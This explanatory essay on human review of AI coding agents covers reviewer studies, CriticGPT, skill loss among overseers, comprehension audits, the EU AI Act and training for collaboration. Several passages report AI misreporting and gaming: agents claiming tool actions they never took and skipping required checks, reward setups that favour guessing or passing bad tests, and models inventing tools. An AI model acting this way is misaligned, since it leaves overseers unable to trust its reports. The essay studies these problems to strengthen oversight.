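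Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an issue whose tests required a function with a particular name, which a correct solution didn't need, so many valid solutions failed. METR's maintainers found this kind of error in only one of the 27 issues they checked for it, a small sample. If an agent keeps working until the tests pass, a bad test can make it replace good code with worse code.

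### What GitHub's AI reviewer did to the workload

An AI reviewer can comment on style and design as well as behaviour, so it might do some of this work for maintainers. GitHub introduced one, Copilot Reviewer, in February 2025. It comments on pull requests, and a human maintainer still decides whether to merge them.

Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, compared 689 maintainers who started using an AI reviewer with 1,902 who didn't. They used the same general method as He and colleagues, on almost 4,000 open-source projects written mainly in Python. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, and each pull request had about 14% more review comments. The tool seems to have added more work than it removed.

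Pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month, then fell below the level in the comparison group. Those from automated accounts kept rising. Most of these accounts were simple programs that follow fixed rules, for example to update a software library. Only 13 of the 119 were AI agents, so the study provides little evidence about pull requests that agents submit by themselves. People probably also used AI to write some of the code they submitted, but the researchers couldn't see how much.

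Compared with all open pull requests that Copilot hadn't reviewed, those it had reviewed were about 4% more likely to be merged at any given moment if a person had submitted them, and about 21% less likely if an automated account had. Because the comparison group included pull requests from both people and automated accounts, the 21% may partly reflect that automated changes wait longer anyway. Copilot's advantage also shrank by about 2% with each doubling in added lines, which is another reason to keep changes small.

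Maintainers chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have done so because they expected more work. In one of the paper's checks, the researchers mark an effect as highly significant even though its standard error is larger than the effect, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Most importantly, the study didn't measure how many defects Copilot caught. A faster merge could mean that Copilot found the problems early, or that the maintainer read less carefully because Copilot had already commented.

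### Two checks with the same blind spots

Suppose 10 of every 100 pull requests have a serious defect. An AI reviewer flags 80% of the defective ones, but also 20% of the sound ones. It therefore flags 26, eight of them correctly, and clears 74, two of which are defective. A developer who reads only the flagged ones skips about three quarters of the reading but misses two defective pull requests.

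She could add another AI reviewer that also catches 80% of defects. If the two make independent errors, the new one misses a fifth of what the original missed:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

If two reviewers each catch 80% of defects and their misses are independent, only 4% of defects get past both. If they miss exactly the same defects, 20% still get through. If the second reviewer catches half of what the first missed, 10% get through. The 80% figures alone aren't enough to tell which case applies.

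Two copies of one model with the same instructions probably miss many of the same errors, and a model that reviews its own code may repeat its mistakes. Using a different model may help, and so may a different kind of check, such as running the program instead of reading it.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, warn that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor. They didn't compare AI reviewers with one another, but their results show that even people and AI tend to fail on the same items. More than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered questions that tested knowledge, reading and the ability to detect deception. The majority answer among people was right on about 50% of the questions. If human and AI errors were independent, the majority answer should also have been right on about half the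 questions the AI got wrong, but the published figures imply that it was right on only about 29%.

In one set of deception tasks, though, people were better at catching social manipulation and the model was better at catching technical threats. A human reviewer could add more by focusing on problems like social manipulation than by repeating the AI's work.

Human reviewers can also lose their independence if they all start from the same AI comments. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a test of this on one paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The original reviewers rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8, while four people who worked from the same AI-written critique rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The critique may have drawn their ratings together, but one paper can't show whether it did, or whether the narrower range was more accurate. The invoice developer could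 protect her judgement by reading the two difficult files before she opens the AI's comments.

A team can estimate how much its checks overlap by planting known faults in code and recording which each check misses. The estimate will be too optimistic if the planted faults are easier to find than real ones.

### AI critiques of AI work

Planted faults also helped to train one of the best-known AI reviewers. This work is part of scalable oversight, the effort to supervise AI systems whose output people can't easily judge. When people can't find the faults in an AI's work, another AI can point out possible faults for them to check. This helps when a criticism is easier to confirm than to come up with, as with the comment about payroll.

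*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-4 to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors put subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one as if they had found it in review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a separate model to predict these rankings and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the separate model would score highly.

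CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors, who typically spent about fifty minutes on each critique. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also flagged trivial problems and reported bugs that didn't exist. People who edited its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and made fewer false reports than CriticGPT alone. They weren't more thorough than CriticGPT, so they helped mainly by removing its mistakes. The code was usually short and lacked the connections between files that make the invoice change risky.

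McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the critique led to a much lower rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly low ratings. The critiques may not explain the whole gap, because CriticGPT also chose which answers people reviewed with them.

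### Experiments with AI-assisted judges

Later experiments tested what kind of help improves people's judgement. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote among people. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, judging 71% correctly compared with the AI's 61%. Using human answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and people had to check only about one sentence in seven.

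The researchers then gave people different kinds of help. Showing them search results and quotations, without the AI's opinion, raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Adding the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made people rely too much on the AI. As people gained practice, even the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the kinds of help that included more of the AI's opinion made them less accurate. A code-review tool might therefore help the developer more by showing her the line where payroll calls the date function than by telling her that the change is "high risk".

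Xu, Dahmani and colleagues combined human and AI answers across a much wider range of tasks and gained almost no accuracy. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time and the combination 69.3%, a difference far too small for the study to detect reliably. A perfect rule for choosing between the two would have reached about 78%. The AI's confidence was a poor basis for that choice, and on the deception tasks it predicted which answers were wrong no better than chance.

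They also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, almost the same as the AI's own. The improvement came mainly from questions the AI got right, with no significant improvement on those it got wrong.

Looking for more information doesn't necessarily help people catch a model's mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies. In one, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In the other, people read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This helped when the model was wrong but brought no overall advantage.

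Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier, more encouraging experiment and concluded that people had probably improved on the AI's answers partly because they had information the AI lacked. Most participants in these experiments were not specialists, so the invoice developer may do better on her own system. Her advantage comes from knowing facts such as which reports the accountants use, and it shrinks if the company writes all of those facts down for the agent.

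### Summaries that can be checked

A summary saves the developer more time if she can check it without reading everything it summarizes. "Payroll now has its own function, and its 40 tests passed," with links to the function and the test results, is more useful than "Payroll is unaffected," which gives her nothing to check. As with permission prompts, those results should come from the software, not from the agent.

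Bousetouane (2026), in *Human-on-the-Bridge*, found that some agents claimed to have recorded or updated something without using the tool for it, and others skipped required checks. Their final answers looked fine, but a program could catch both faults by comparing the answers with the record of tool calls. In his approach, experts decide beforehand what an agent must do and what counts as a failure, and software applies those rules to every run. He separates these findings from AI judges' scores, which depend more on the judge. Bousetouane is affiliated with the maker of the testing tool, so independent results would be stronger evidence.

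A record of tool calls can show that the agent ran the payroll tests, but not that those tests were adequate. A summary can be accurate and still leave out the one file that matters. The developer should occasionally compare a summary with the full change to find out what the summaries tend to omit.

### Choosing what to read

If there are too many summaries to read, the reviewer has to decide which changes to read closely. She can rank them by risk. McAleese and colleagues found that people caught more problems when they started with the answers with the highest-scoring critiques. Ranking by the AI's confidence is less reliable. It helped with Jain and colleagues' fact-checking but hardly at all with the broader set of tasks.

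The developer can also rank changes using facts about them, such as whether they affect payments or a function that other programs share. But any ranking can miss certain kinds of problems, and she won't find out if she never reads low-ranked work, so she should also read some changes chosen at random.

Suppose 1% of outputs are faulty and she checks 300 at random. The chance that none of them is faulty is:

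0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

She therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one fault if she recognises every fault she reads. If she recognises only 60% of them, the chance falls to about 84%, and she would have to check about 500 outputs to raise it back to 95%.

If the agents produced 10,000 outputs, about 100 are faulty, and a sample of 300 contains only about three of those. She learns roughly how common the faults are, but she still has to find the other 97 or so.

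Suppose just one of the 10,000 outputs would erase the customer database. A sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it, so even if she finds nothing wrong in the sample, she has little reason to think no such output exists. For damage that must not happen even once, she needs a safeguard that covers every output, such as a sandbox.

### Auditing what people understand

The same sampling can test whether the people responsible for the work understand it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, the source of the earlier data on pull requests, proposes this for leading AI companies. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or engineering and question those responsible, much as examiners question a student about a thesis.

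The auditors would first study the work themselves, then call a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps ninety minutes. The team could use AI to find and display parts of the work but not to answer questions. The auditors would ask how the work was designed, what it depends on, how it can fail and why it changed. For each important aspect, at least one person would have to show that they had understood it when the team approved the work. Nobody would have to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, since researchers often don't know.

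If the team failed, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depended on the work, including for internal use, until the team fixed the gap. After repeated failures, the unit could lose its permission to release anything, and the company could have to withdraw earlier releases. A team with a minor gap would pass conditionally, with a deadline for fixing it. Teams could appeal, and the company couldn't punish individuals for a poor result.

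Some audits would be random, and others would target work that seemed poorly understood. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in twenty would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. The authors propose reporting random and targeted audits separately, because the failure rate among targeted projects is a poor guide to the rate among the rest.

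An audit could reveal that a team doesn't understand work it has approved. If the invoice developer had merged the code without reading it, she would struggle to explain why payroll has its own function. But a team can understand its work and still be wrong. The developer might be able to explain every line and still have misread the tax rules. Audits also add to the demands on the few experts who can examine advanced research.

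The authors expect some teams to cram for the meeting, but hope that short notice and unplanned questions will make this difficult. They acknowledge that auditors may be reluctant to fail a company that pays them or controls their access, and that competition could lead companies to weaken the rules. Government-mandated audits, with auditors the company couldn't choose, would reduce both risks. Nobody has yet tried the procedure at an AI company. The authors suggest starting with a pilot in which a failure wouldn't stop any work, which could give a first estimate of how often teams can't explain what they have approved.

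## What supervising agents does to the supervisor

A developer who can't explain code she approved might have been able to write it herself a few years earlier. Agents now do much of the work that would have kept her in practice. If supervising agents makes her worse at reviewing their work, a review process that works today could fail later, even if the agents stay the same.

Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She warned that designers could leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator has to check that the system is working and, when it isn't, call someone more experienced or take over. Taking over requires skill at the controls, and finding the fault requires understanding the process. Operators used to practise both by running the plant every day, but now the machine runs it.

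Bainbridge also argued that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder (quoted in Human Factors 101, *The Ironies of Automation*, 2020). Suppose the invoice developer used to fix a dozen small date bugs a year, and each one taught her a little about which programs depend on the date function. Agents now fix eleven of them and leave her the one they couldn't solve. That bug may be harder for her than it once would have been, because she hasn't looked at the code for months.

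A company can't avoid this by hiring less skilled people to watch the agents. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), Bainbridge argued that unskilled monitors wouldn't know what to look for. Operators may therefore need more training after automation, even though they do less of the work.

Part of her argument applies less to software, because slow reactions are usually a smaller problem for developers than lost understanding. A pilot may have only seconds to take over, while a developer can often stop the agent and spend an afternoon reading the code. That is enough time to relearn how one function works, but not how to program.

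### Bias, attention, awareness and skill

A supervisor can miss a mistake for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Suppose the agent reports that nothing else uses the date function, but a search result on the developer's screen lists a payroll file that does. She shows automation bias if she notices the file and still believes the agent. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an article about what aviation can teach AI designers, describes a similar problem with early autopilots. Some pilots accepted the autopilot's output blindly, and others failed to act because it hadn't alerted them.

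Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention when little happens. The same article describes a classic study in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. A developer whose attention has drifted won't notice the payroll file.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. In 1985, the crew of China Airlines Flight 006 relied on the autopilot during an engine failure. The pilot presumably still knew how to fly a Boeing 747, but he became disoriented and lost track of what the plane was doing, and it plunged 30,000 feet.

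A supervisor who has lost a skill may be unable to do what a situation requires, even when alert and well informed. Pilots who rarely fly by hand can become less skilled at it, so airlines have them practise in simulators, where they have to diagnose deliberately introduced faults as well as control the aircraft.

The developer can recover her attention by taking a break, but she would have to relearn a programming language she has forgotten. A good summary can restore her situation awareness in minutes, though she can be misled if she puts too much trust in a summary that is wrong. Researchers can measure automation bias in an hour-long experiment, but it takes them much longer to show that someone has lost a skill that took years to build.

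### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

In a 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to agents, summing it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate less often look for evidence, compare explanations and question their first answer, so the judgement they need for review gets weaker. Novices may never develop that judgement, and experts may rely too much on agents when they work slightly outside their own field. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that developers will train later agents on careless approvals.

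The evidence cited here does not establish that people who supervise agents for months get worse at it. Some of it is weak, including programmers' own accounts of struggling to stay attentive and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays. Much of the rest concerns other kinds of automation.

People who supervise agents also still practice some skills. A developer who carefully reads ten pull requests a day gets plenty of practice at reading code, but little at writing or repairing it. The claim is therefore most plausible for skills that review doesn't exercise, or for people who approve changes without reading them.

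### Learning to code with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked whether AI stops people from acquiring a skill in the first place. They recruited 52 people who regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to finish two tasks as fast as possible, then took a quiz without AI.

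The people with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, a statistically significant difference. The paper gives this as 17%, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on questions about reading code. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how the library fails. The smaller gap on reading code is partly reassuring for reviewers, since that is mostly what they do, but they also need to recognise faults and work out their causes. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to compare question types, so this result is weaker evidence than the overall score.

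They also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
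| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 percentage points higher. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant. The more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway.

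The quiz immediately followed a single session, so it can't show whether the AI users would have caught up after a few weeks on a real project. The participants also earned a flat fee and had been told to hurry, so they had less reason to understand the code than an employee who will have to maintain it.

Nobody in the experiment supervised an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning even more, because people who use them spend less time thinking about what to ask. Their prediction is plausible but untested. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, points out that people will still need coding skills to catch an AI's errors and guide its work. A developer who never learns Trio will struggle to judge whether an agent has used it properly.

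### Endoscopists before and after AI

A separate question is whether experienced people lose a skill they already have. Some of the most direct evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer.

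In late 2021, the clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of the 648 after. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

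Other things had changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that doctors may have been more tired or had less time. He also questions whether doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

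The results with AI switched on also make the drop harder to interpret. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, still below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had become careless only when the AI was off, the rate with AI should have been at least as high as before. Either they had also begun to search less carefully with AI, or something else, such as the heavier workload, had lowered both rates.

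Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for an effect that lasts after the AI is removed. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least five millimetres. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, so the figures in this table are comparable only within a row.

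| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, during the months when they also used it | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not measured |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group was significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may disappear once the AI is gone. Their data can't confirm this, because their doctors did no colonoscopies without AI during the months they were using it.

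The Norwegian results don't rule out a lasting loss either. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Of the seven less experienced doctors, three performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For this group, that phase came about 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

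Other evidence also suggests that people put in less effort when they expect AI to help. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians were worse at detecting breast cancer on mammograms when they expected AI support. Expecting help is unlikely to erase a skill, so the physicians were probably looking less carefully. Evidence of lasting skill loss is scarcer. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

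The effect on people who supervise agents could be larger. An endoscopist using AI still moves the camera and inspects the bowel, whereas a developer who delegates everything may write no code for months. But the developer can usually study a line of code for as long as she likes, while an endoscopist has to notice a growth as the camera passes.

### The objection that people will adapt

Some critics expect people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. If so, companies could be designing their work around a temporary problem. The Norwegian doctors returned to roughly their old performance, which gives this view some support.

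Judging a search result is different from authorising an action, and Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents are also changing faster than people can adapt. They cite research in which training models to reason better also made them more likely to make up tools or misuse real ones. A developer who has learned where this year's agent fails may misjudge where next year's will fail. This rapid change also makes Mitchell and colleagues' own evidence less certain, because findings about people using older AI may not apply to newer agents.

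Adapting also depends on feedback. Someone who clicks on a useless search result usually finds out within seconds, but a developer who approves a bad change may never find out. Some people in Salerno and colleagues' survey became less careful over time. They may have had safer agents, but people would also relax if the agents' mistakes had only become harder to notice.

### Deciding before seeing the agent's answer

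Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, drawn largely from research on older automation and decision aids, but they don't test any of them on people who supervise agents.

One approach is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two similar measures in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some saw it only if they asked, and some had to wait for it. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions because they make people think before they accept an answer.

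With these measures, people followed the AI's wrong advice less often than when they saw only its answer and an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The measures also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than they helped others. A company that sells coding agents may hesitate to add a feature that users dislike, and users will probably turn it off if they can.

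Agents also make the method harder to use. The developer can choose an ingredient before she sees the AI's choice, but she can't decide whether to merge code she hasn't seen. Before reading the code, she can still write down roughly how many files the change should affect and what else might depend on it. If she expected three files and the agent changed 30, she knows what to ask about. This takes a minute, so she could do it for any change that affects payments without slowing down every review.

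Related measures have had mixed results with agents. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, may have helped its overseers by pausing to consult them, but writing rules in advance didn't help people in Yan's experiment.

### Planted errors

A company can also plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether reviewers catch them. Suppose one change in 500 has a serious fault and the developer reviews ten a day. She would see a real fault only about every ten weeks, too rarely to keep her alert or to show whether she still notices them. If the company plants one a week, she gets ten times as many chances to catch one. If she approves a planted fault, the software has to keep it from reaching customers.

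Tests with planted faults give only a rough estimate of one person's detection rate. If a reviewer catches seven of ten faults, her true rate could plausibly be from 35% to 93%. If 20 reviewers together catch 140 of 200, the team's rate is probably between 63% and 76%, which is precise enough to show whether the team is getting much worse.

Anthropic planted commands to test how carefully people answer permission prompts, so this method can measure how well people oversee an agent. The experiment didn't test whether planting errors regularly improves their oversight.

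### Rotation, practice and separate roles

Breaks and rotation mainly counter falling attention. The half-hour limit in the classic study suggests that a developer shouldn't watch agents all morning, though reading code is more engaging than waiting for a rare signal. Mitchell and colleagues propose sharing long runs among several people and having each person alternate between work with and without AI. But a colleague who takes over halfway through a run doesn't know what the agent has already tried. Rotation can therefore improve attention but reduce situation awareness, unless the team allows time for a proper handover.

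Regular practice without AI is the most direct remedy for lost skill, and it may reduce productivity less than expected. If agents make the developer 1.5 times as productive and she works without them one day in ten, her average falls from 1.5 to 1.45, about 3%. We can't tell from the studies of endoscopists and programmers how much practice is enough.

Getting people to work without AI may also be difficult. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the participants who weren't allowed to use AI used it anyway. In another pilot, 25% still did after a stricter warning. These people were paid to complete an online task, but a developer with a deadline may be tempted too. She could instead keep using the agent and ask it to explain the code it writes, as the higher-scoring participants did, though nobody has shown that this preserves skills over years.

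Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that work be reviewed by someone who doesn't benefit from its approval. If the invoice developer needs the fix to meet her target, she has a reason to overlook a doubtful line. A colleague doesn't have that reason but may not know about payroll, so she should tell him what she knows and let him decide. The company must also give him time to review the work. Measuring productivity by merged pull requests, as the company in He and colleagues' study did, rewards authors for getting their code approved but not reviewers for finding faults.

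These three remedies make sense, and airlines' use of simulators is a good precedent for practice. But Mitchell and colleagues don't report trials showing that any of the three improves oversight of AI agents.

### Monitoring the reviewers

To find out whether a remedy works, a company has to measure how well people review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether people disagree with the agent less as they tire, and whether they ask for more information when more is at stake.

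Tracking how people review agents' work is a form of workplace surveillance. A company could collect the data to schedule better breaks and later use it to decide whom to promote or dismiss. Reviewers who know this may also improve their numbers without reviewing any better. For example, if managers question every review that takes less than five minutes, reviewers can leave the page open while they do something else.

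The measurements are ambiguous even when nobody manipulates them. Shorter reviews could mean the developer is tired or the agent now writes clearer code. Planted errors are better evidence because the company knows what the reviewer should find. The company could also report only team results and promise not to use them against individuals, as in the proposal for comprehension audits. This would make it harder to identify a reviewer who needs help, but people would have less reason to hide their mistakes.

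### What EU law asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that fixes invoice dates probably wouldn't count. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

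- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two people generally have to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

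These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU delayed them with its Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts.

Article 14 covers most of the problems described here, but it focuses on what the people overseeing a system are able to do, and doesn't set a minimum time for each decision or a minimum share of errors they must catch. Knowing about automation bias may not protect people from it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, knowing about agents' security problems didn't seem to make developers more careful. Much will depend on how strictly regulators interpret the requirement that oversight be effective.

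Ben Green thinks such rules can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The requirement then makes a faulty system look acceptable. Suppose an agency buys an unreliable program for detecting benefit fraud and has a caseworker approve each accusation. The agency can tell critics that a human makes the decision, even if the caseworker almost never disagrees with the program. When the agency accuses an innocent family, the caseworker may take the blame instead of the agency that chose the program.

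If an agency removed the caseworker and changed nothing else, a family might have no one to listen to them and reverse a mistake, and the agency would lose a check that catches some errors. Green instead wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm. The public would then review the justification and evidence. His proposal concerns governments, but a company could test the oversight of its agents in the same way, by planting errors for reviewers to find before it relies on their approval. If the reviewers missed most of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the company would need another safeguard.

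## Training and testing agents for collaboration

A company whose reviewers miss planted errors can change its review process or look for an agent that is easier to supervise. How easy an agent is to supervise depends partly on what its developers rewarded during training.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a coding task, the score might be 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Suppose the invoice agent trains this way, with nobody available to answer questions. If it guesses which time zone to use and is right 60% of the time, it scores 0.6 on average. If it stops to ask, it scores 0. Training would therefore make guessing more likely, even though in real use, a developer could answer in a minute.

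A score based only on tests also doesn't measure how hard the work is to review. A fix that changes two files gets the same score as one that changes thirty if both pass.

Human ratings can cause a similar problem when people rate one reply at a time. A program that looks finished may get a higher rating than a clarifying question because the rater doesn't yet know that the program is based on a wrong guess.

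### Judging a reply by what follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, rewarded a model's replies for their effect on the rest of the conversation. Their method has five steps:

1. The model reads the conversation so far and writes a possible reply.
2. A second language model plays the user. It knows the user's goal, which the first model can't see, and the two continue the conversation for a few turns.
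3. Software scores the whole conversation.
4. The software repeats this with other possible continuations and averages the scores. The average is the reply's reward.
5. Training makes replies with high rewards more likely.

The reward for a reply is:

reward = E[S − min(λT, 1) + J]

S measures success at the task, such as whether the final code passes its tests. T is the amount of text in the conversation, and λ sets how heavily that length is penalized, with the penalty capped at 1. J is a score from 0 to 1 that another language model gives for qualities such as engagement. E is the average over the simulated continuations.

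Suppose the invoice agent can either write a fix at once or ask which time zone should count. If it writes the fix, S averages 0.4 across the continuations, the length penalty is 0.5 because the user has to explain what went wrong, and J is 0.3, for a reward of 0.2. If it asks the question, S averages 0.9, the penalty is 0.3 and J is 0.7, for a higher reward of 1.3, even though the question contains no code.

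In an example from the paper, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The original model also converted the text to lower case and removed common words without being asked. The trained model first asked about the user's preferences, and its final code passed every test. When a language model judged the two opening replies only for helpfulness, it preferred the one with the unrequested steps. Both replies scored zero when only the immediate result counted, because one was wrong and the other contained no solution. The reply that asked about preferences scored much higher only when the simulated conversation continued for two or three turns.

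Wu, Galley and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and compared it with the same model instructed to ask questions. In simulated conversations, the trained model did 18.5% better on average at writing, coding and mathematics. This improvement is relative, and the scores were low. In coding, one trained version solved 13% of the problems, up from 11%.

They also had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%, or about three minutes of a half-hour session. People who used the model that had only been told to ask questions took the longest, and one of them complained that it asked "the same questions over and over".

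These participants were writing short documents and could judge the result by whether they liked it, so the study doesn't show that the method would help a developer supervise an agent that edits thirty files. The trained model also asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

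### Rewarding questions that are easy to answer

CollabLLM penalizes long exchanges, but a short question can also take a lot of work to answer. A developer might need an hour to answer "Which other programs use this function?" *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou et al., 2025) therefore bases part of the reward on the effort needed to answer each question.

They made precise coding and research requests vague, as in *Ambig-SWE*, and gave the full version to a simulated user. A question counts as low-effort if the full request contains the answer. It counts as medium-effort if the user thinks about it but can't answer, and as high-effort if the user would have to do extra work, such as reading the code. The total reward has three parts:

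- a score for completing the task
- a bonus of 0.05 if every question is low-effort, minus 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one
- a bonus of 0.05 for following the user's preferences about how to interact, minus a penalty for each violation.

Some simulated users wanted no questions, and others wanted them only at the beginning. Suppose two agents each earn 0.6 for the task, and both follow the user's preferences. One asks two easy questions and gets a total of 0.70. The other asks a single question that requires the user to read the code, and gets a total of 0.15.

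The training formula keeps each total between 0 and 1, so an agent that has already failed the task loses almost nothing more by pestering the user.

Sun and colleagues also trained a copy of the same model on task success alone, which tests whether that reward harms collaboration. The table shows scores out of 100 on a coding task in which agents had to find the functions that needed changing.

| Model | Finding the right functions | Low-effort interaction | Following preferences |
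|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Trained on task success alone | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Trained on all three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |

Training on task success alone made the model much better at both the coding and research tasks, but worse at following preferences. The evidence that this training harms the model's questioning is weaker, because the interaction score fell by about one point in coding and rose by two in research. Adding the other rewards improved both questioning and preference-following, with almost no loss of task success.

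The comparison with GPT-5 is less fair because the researchers trained their model on most of the preferences they tested, whereas GPT-5 had no such training. The interaction score also penalises an agent for answering a vague request wrongly without first asking for clarification, so it partly measures success at the task.

### A shared workspace

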